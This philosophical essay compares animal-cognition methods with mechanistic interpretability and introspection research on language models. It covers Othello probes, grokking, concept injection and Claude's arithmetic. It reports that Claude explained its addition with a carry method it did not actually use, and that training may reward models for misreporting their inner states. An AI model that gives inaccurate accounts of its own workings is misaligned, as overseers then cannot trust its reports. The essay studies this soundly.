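Gordon Burghardt, an American psychologist who studies reptiles, gave self-projection a limited role in what he called *critical anthropomorphism*. A researcher imagines the animal's situation, using what is known about its senses, natural history and past behaviour. She uses her intuitions to form hypotheses, which she tests by experiment. If the animal doesn't do what she predicted, she gives up the hypothesis, however natural it seemed.

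One of Burghardt's examples is the hognose snake, which rolls onto its back and lies still with its mouth open when threatened. If you were pretending to be dead, you would want to know whether the predator was still watching. Burghardt and Harry Greene therefore measured how long young snakes took to recover with a person staring at them, with a person looking away, and with nobody there. The snakes took longest when the person stared and recovered soonest when alone.

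The researcher got the idea for the experiment by imagining being the snake, but the result does not prove that the snake thinks what the researcher imagined. A snake might respond to a pair of eyes without any idea that they belong to someone who sees. Povinelli and Vonk made the same objection about chimpanzees, and it is more plausible here because the snake has shown only one response to one kind of cue.

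Self-projection has therefore been more useful in animal research for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Tests can show that it credits an animal with too much understanding or too little. Pfungst's experiments showed that Hans couldn't do the arithmetic that people had credited him with, while the food-competition experiments suggested that chimpanzees understood more than the begging experiments had indicated. But behaviour alone has not settled whether an ape represents what another animal *sees* or only where that animal has been looking.

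## Evidence from inside the system

Researchers can record every internal step a computer takes, alter one, and run the machine again. They can't do anything very similar with an ape, which would mean stopping it in the middle of a task, changing what it remembers seeing, and watching whether it now begs from someone else. But it is hard to know which discoveries about a machine's workings should change anyone's mind about whether it understands.

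Searle took up this question in answering what he called the *combination reply*, which describes a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull, programmed with all the synapses of a human brain. The robot behaves exactly like a person, and we are to consider it as a single system. Searle admitted that we would credit this robot with a mind until we knew more about it, though he thought that only its looks and behaviour would persuade us. He said that if we then found a man inside, matching meaningless symbols by rule and sending the results to the motors, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

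If we learned that a robot runs on a program, we would no longer need a mind to explain what it did, just as Pfungst no longer needed arithmetic to explain Clever Hans's answers. But Pfungst could also use his discovery to predict when Hans would fail, whereas we can't predict any failures from knowing only that the robot runs on a program. Learning *which* program it runs is much more informative, because a robot that looks up stored sums will fail on new ones, unlike one with a general method for adding.

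Searle would regard both robots as dummies, but the difference between them matters a good deal to anyone who thinks understanding is at least partly an ability.

### How researchers find a mechanism

A neural network passes information through layers of simple units. Its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can read all these numbers, but they aren't labeled. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to work out what they do. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) survey the field's results and ask what they imply about understanding.

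One of their main examples is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player may place a disc only where it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change many squares, so it is hard to tell from a list of moves what the board looks like. The researchers never gave the network a picture of the board or the rules. It still produced legal moves very reliably, even after an opening they had kept out of its training.

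To find out whether the network was keeping track of the board, the researchers went through three steps.

1. They trained a *probe*, a separate and much simpler program, to predict the state of a square from the network's activations.
2. They intervened, changing the activations so that, according to the probe, a disc had the opposite colour.
3. They checked whether the network's next move was legal on the altered board.

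The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant (**w** · **x** + *b*). A positive total means that the feature is present. Li's simple probes did badly, but more complex ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. A complex probe is weaker evidence, because it might be computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the model. Beckmann and Queloz compare the worry to finding jet streams in a climate simulation, which an expert could do even though nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams.

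Neel Nanda and colleagues later got simple probes to read the whole board almost perfectly. They did this by classifying each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is there. The network might never use it, which is why the second and third steps matter. When the researchers changed the colour of a disc in the network's activations, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compared this to a crow outside a window that hears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. On its perch, the players find seeds laid out like their board. If they rearrange the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it would be hard to maintain that the crow was just repeating sounds.

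The experiments show that the network could use a model of the board, but not that it did so for every move. It seemed to rely on this model less towards the end of a game, and other researchers found that it also had many narrow rules, including some that applied only after a move to one particular square.

### A network that learned to add

The clearest case of a network moving from memorised answers to a general method comes from another study by Nanda and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail. The task was *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The researchers used a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. They gave a one-layer network many such sums with their answers, but no rules.

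The network soon got all its training sums right but did poorly on sums it hadn't seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. It happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which favoured something more compact than a mass of stored answers.

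The researchers then worked out what the network was doing. To add *a* and *b*, it goes through roughly these steps.

1. It represents each number as an angle. The number *n* becomes the angle 2π*kn*/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as *n* goes from 0 to 113.
2. It combines the two angles using the formulas taught in trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
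3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this at five frequencies and combines the scores.

The wrapping happens automatically, because an angle that goes past a full circle ends at the same point as a smaller angle. The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency can't clearly separate the right answer from the others. Two frequencies are enough to illustrate this for 55 + 71.

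| Possible answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

At the low frequency, 14 scores almost the same as 13. At the high frequency, 14 scores much lower, but 30 scores nearly as high as 13. Only 13, the correct answer, scores highly at both frequencies.

To find out when this method had developed, the researchers used *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network and seeing what it can no longer do. At various points in training, they tested the network with the general method disabled, then with everything else disabled. The general method had formed before the jump in accuracy, which came as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

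Millière and Rathkopf treat this as another way for a competent system to fail a test. The stored answers interfered with a method the network already had. Someone who tested it on new sums shortly before the jump would have wrongly concluded that it had only memorised. Testing it on the training sums couldn't have shown whether it had the general method, since it got those right both before and after learning it.

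It is less clear that this amounts to understanding modular addition. The network has a procedure that covers every case, and many people who can read a clock couldn't write one down. But it can't use the procedure to work out what day of the week it will be in ten days, and it can't explain anything. Ryle held that understanding requires a range of related performances, and the network's range is extremely narrow.

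### Claude's sum and Claude's explanation

Larger models do addition less tidily. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which internal features influence which others in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. One of its examples was 36 + 59.

Claude used several paths at once. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary, one path estimated the total at around 92, another computed its last digit as 5, and a third computed its last two digits as 95. The estimate is too rough to give the answer by itself, and the third path leaves open whether the total is 95 or 195. Together they give 95, because the estimate rules out 195.

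When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it isn't how Claude did it. A likely reason is that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately, because that helped it predict the right answers.

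The false explanation doesn't show that Claude can't add, just as a cyclist with a mistaken theory of balance can still ride. But it does raise a problem for Turing's oral examination, in which the examiner assumes that a student's answer and explanation come from the same source. Claude's came from different sources, so an examiner would learn more by giving it harder sums than by asking how it did the first one.

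### Mechanisms that might count as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to decide which internal mechanisms are signs of understanding. They start from the idea, which they trace to Wittgenstein and later philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. The mechanism is a *feature*, a direction in the network's activations that responds to the thing however it is presented.
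- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and in some cases keeps up with changes, as the Othello network did.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The mechanism is a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out a general procedure, as in modular addition.

Research on a Golden Gate Bridge feature shows how demanding the first kind is. Adly Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. To rule out a feature for bridges or landmarks in general, they checked that only this bridge produced its strongest responses. Then they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude would ordinarily answer that it had none, but now it answered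 that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature also affected Claude's answers.

Someone who agrees with Searle will object that none of this is understanding. Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer-simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why simulated understanding should be any different. The comparison doesn't work for addition, since a machine that simulates adding 36 and 59 also gets 95. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and mapping more circuits won't settle this. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that the mechanisms are functionally analogous to central parts of human understanding.

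A second objection is that their list may also be modelled on humans. Concepts, facts and principles are the categories philosophers use to describe human knowledge, and a very different mind might not divide things up that way. The Othello research gives this objection some support. The first simple probes failed because the researchers described the board as a spectator would, in black and white, while the network encoded it by whose turn it was. If nobody had thought of the second description, the network might still seem to have no clear model of the board. Beckmann and Queloz also count it in the network's favour that people can read its representation of the board. That made the representation easier to find, but an alien might keep track of a game perfectly well in a format no human could understand.

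The objection succeeds against only part of the proposal. People don't add hours on a clock by multiplying sines and cosines, yet Beckmann and Queloz place the network that does so in their highest category. They were impressed by how much the method covers, so they are not guilty of mechanistic chauvinism in this case.

Beckmann and Queloz's emphasis on economy is harder to defend. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general circuits, and compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we can override them and try to explain a lot with a few principles, and that this is why we can trust someone who understands a subject. On this view, a mind with a thousand overlapping methods that always worked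 would still lack something.

The thousand methods may conflict, which is a reason to worry about them that doesn't depend on how humans think. Researchers who studied how models handle syllogisms found a circuit that follows the logic correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. People are also more likely to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. If the methods agreed in every case, including new ones, it is hard to see what they would lack apart from elegance.

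Jack Merullo and colleagues found a way to partly separate a model's recall from its more general reasoning. They removed the parts of the model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unaffected. Since a single model can answer one question by recall and the next by a more general method, it makes sense to ask how it handled a particular task.

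The proposal works best if we treat finding a mechanism as evidence of understanding but conclude little from not finding one. A general circuit is a good reason to think that a system's correct answers aren't a fluke. Failing to find one may only mean that nobody has looked for the right thing, and much of a large commercial model remains unexamined.

### Asking the machine

Another possibility is to ask the machine. Searle imagined doing the machine's work and introspected on his own mind, which critics said was the wrong mind to examine. If a machine could introspect, its reports would at least be about the mind in question.

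Perez and Long think such reports could become useful evidence, though they aren't confident of it. Besides training models on questions about themselves with checkable answers, they would require a model to have a strong general tendency to tell the truth and no incentive to misreport. At present, the people who rate a model's answers during training may reward it for claiming to have feelings or for denying that it has them. The model's answers should also hold up when it is presented with contrary evidence. Finally, something inside the model that is plausibly related to the reported state should help cause the report. For a report of pain, this might be a prediction of how much reward is coming. Perez and Long warn that training a model to introspect could change the states that researchers want to learn about.

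Claude's explanation of its sum does not meet the causal requirement, because carrying the 1 had no part in producing the answer. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) base their definition of introspection on this requirement in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report.

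Comșa and Shanahan tried the definition on two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, they asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of the creative process. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times to get the rhythm right. It can't read aloud, and they conclude that the description almost certainly imitates what human writers say.

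The second example concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gemini has no direct access to this setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high temperature it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The setting affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer, so these reports meet the definition. (Gemini wasn't always right, and the researchers didn't try to measure how often it was.)

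The obvious objection is that anyone could have guessed the temperature from that sentence. We wouldn't normally call it introspection when a man reads his own diary and concludes he must have been unhappy. Comșa and Shanahan reply that, on some theories, people learn about their own minds in much this way, by reasoning about themselves as they do about others. That may be true, but researchers learn nothing from such a report that they couldn't have learned by reading the text themselves.

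### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, designed an experiment to rule out this kind of inference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for a model's report on its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that influence must be internal, so that the model isn't just reading its own output. The model must also represent that it is in that state before it reports it. If a researcher makes a model more inclined to say "love", and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", it meets the first three requirements without having represented that it is thinking about love.

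The method, *concept injection*, goes as follows.

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for dust.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
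3. Add the pattern to the model's activations while it replies.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, identifies it, and says so *before* mentioning the word.

The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have based its answer on its own earlier words. In one such reply, the model denied noticing anything, unexpectedly said "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then reversed its answer.

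Lindsey tested only Anthropic models, and the most capable of them, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, performed best. The table gives some of the figures for Opus 4.1.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected, at the best layer and strength | about 20% successes |
| Nothing injected | 0 false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random pattern injected, at greater strength | 9 detections in 100 trials |
| Concept injected, with permission to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | 18% detections in 50 trials |
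| Concept injected, but the model is asked only whether it is experiencing anything unusual | 2 replies in 50 that suggest introspection |

The model succeeds only about 20% of the time, even at the settings that suit it best. If the pattern is too weak, the model doesn't report it, and if it is too strong, the model talks about dust as though it could see some. But 20% is much more than nothing, given that the model never raised a false alarm.

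Lindsey checked some more mundane explanations. Injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes, but it didn't do so on unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. Injection might also make the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a chance to do so. The fourth condition in the table tests this by giving the model that chance whether or not it claims to have detected anything, and the detection rate hardly changed.

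In another experiment, Lindsey made the model reply to an unrelated sentence with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that, without asking it to look for injected thoughts. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for bread before the reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word and to invent a reason. Injecting the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its activations before it spoke, which a reader of the conversation couldn't know.

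These are good reasons to think some models can monitor some of their internal states, but they don't show how much the models know about those states. Lindsey suggests the mechanism might be quite shallow, for instance a detector that responds when activity is unusual for the context. Once it has responded, the injected pattern would push the model towards talking about dust anyway. The experiment also doesn't directly establish the fourth requirement, that the model represents having a thought about dust rather than just dust. Nobody can check the model's further claim that the thought feels like an intrusion.

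Detecting an injection is different from identifying it. When Lindsey injected random patterns, the model sometimes reported a thought, but he could find no pattern in the words it named. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), grades the two separately, using one set of instructions to judge whether the model detected something and another to judge whether it also named the right concept. The model is told that half the trials will contain an injected word.

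### Self-monitoring without understanding

Even a model that detected every injection might not understand much. A car's oil warning light can be accurate, and the oil pressure causes it to come on, but the car doesn't understand engines. Naming the injected concept is harder, because the model has to get from a pattern of activity to the right word. Still, a model could correctly name "justice" as the injected concept and be very bad at telling a just decision from an unjust one.

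Understanding doesn't require accurate self-monitoring either. The woman in Lyon followed directions in a language she believed she had forgotten, and Claude adds correctly even though its explanation of how it adds is false. A machine's report that it doesn't understand a subject might also be wrong.

Better self-reports wouldn't persuade Searle either. If someone asked his room, in Chinese, whether it understood Chinese, the man inside could send out a yes just by following the rulebook. Suppose the rules instead made the answer depend on an elaborate check of the ledger and the scratch paper. The reply would then be an accurate report with the right kind of cause, but the man who carried out the check still wouldn't know that anyone had asked a question. Searle's critics would answer, as they did about the original room, that this is evidence only about the man.
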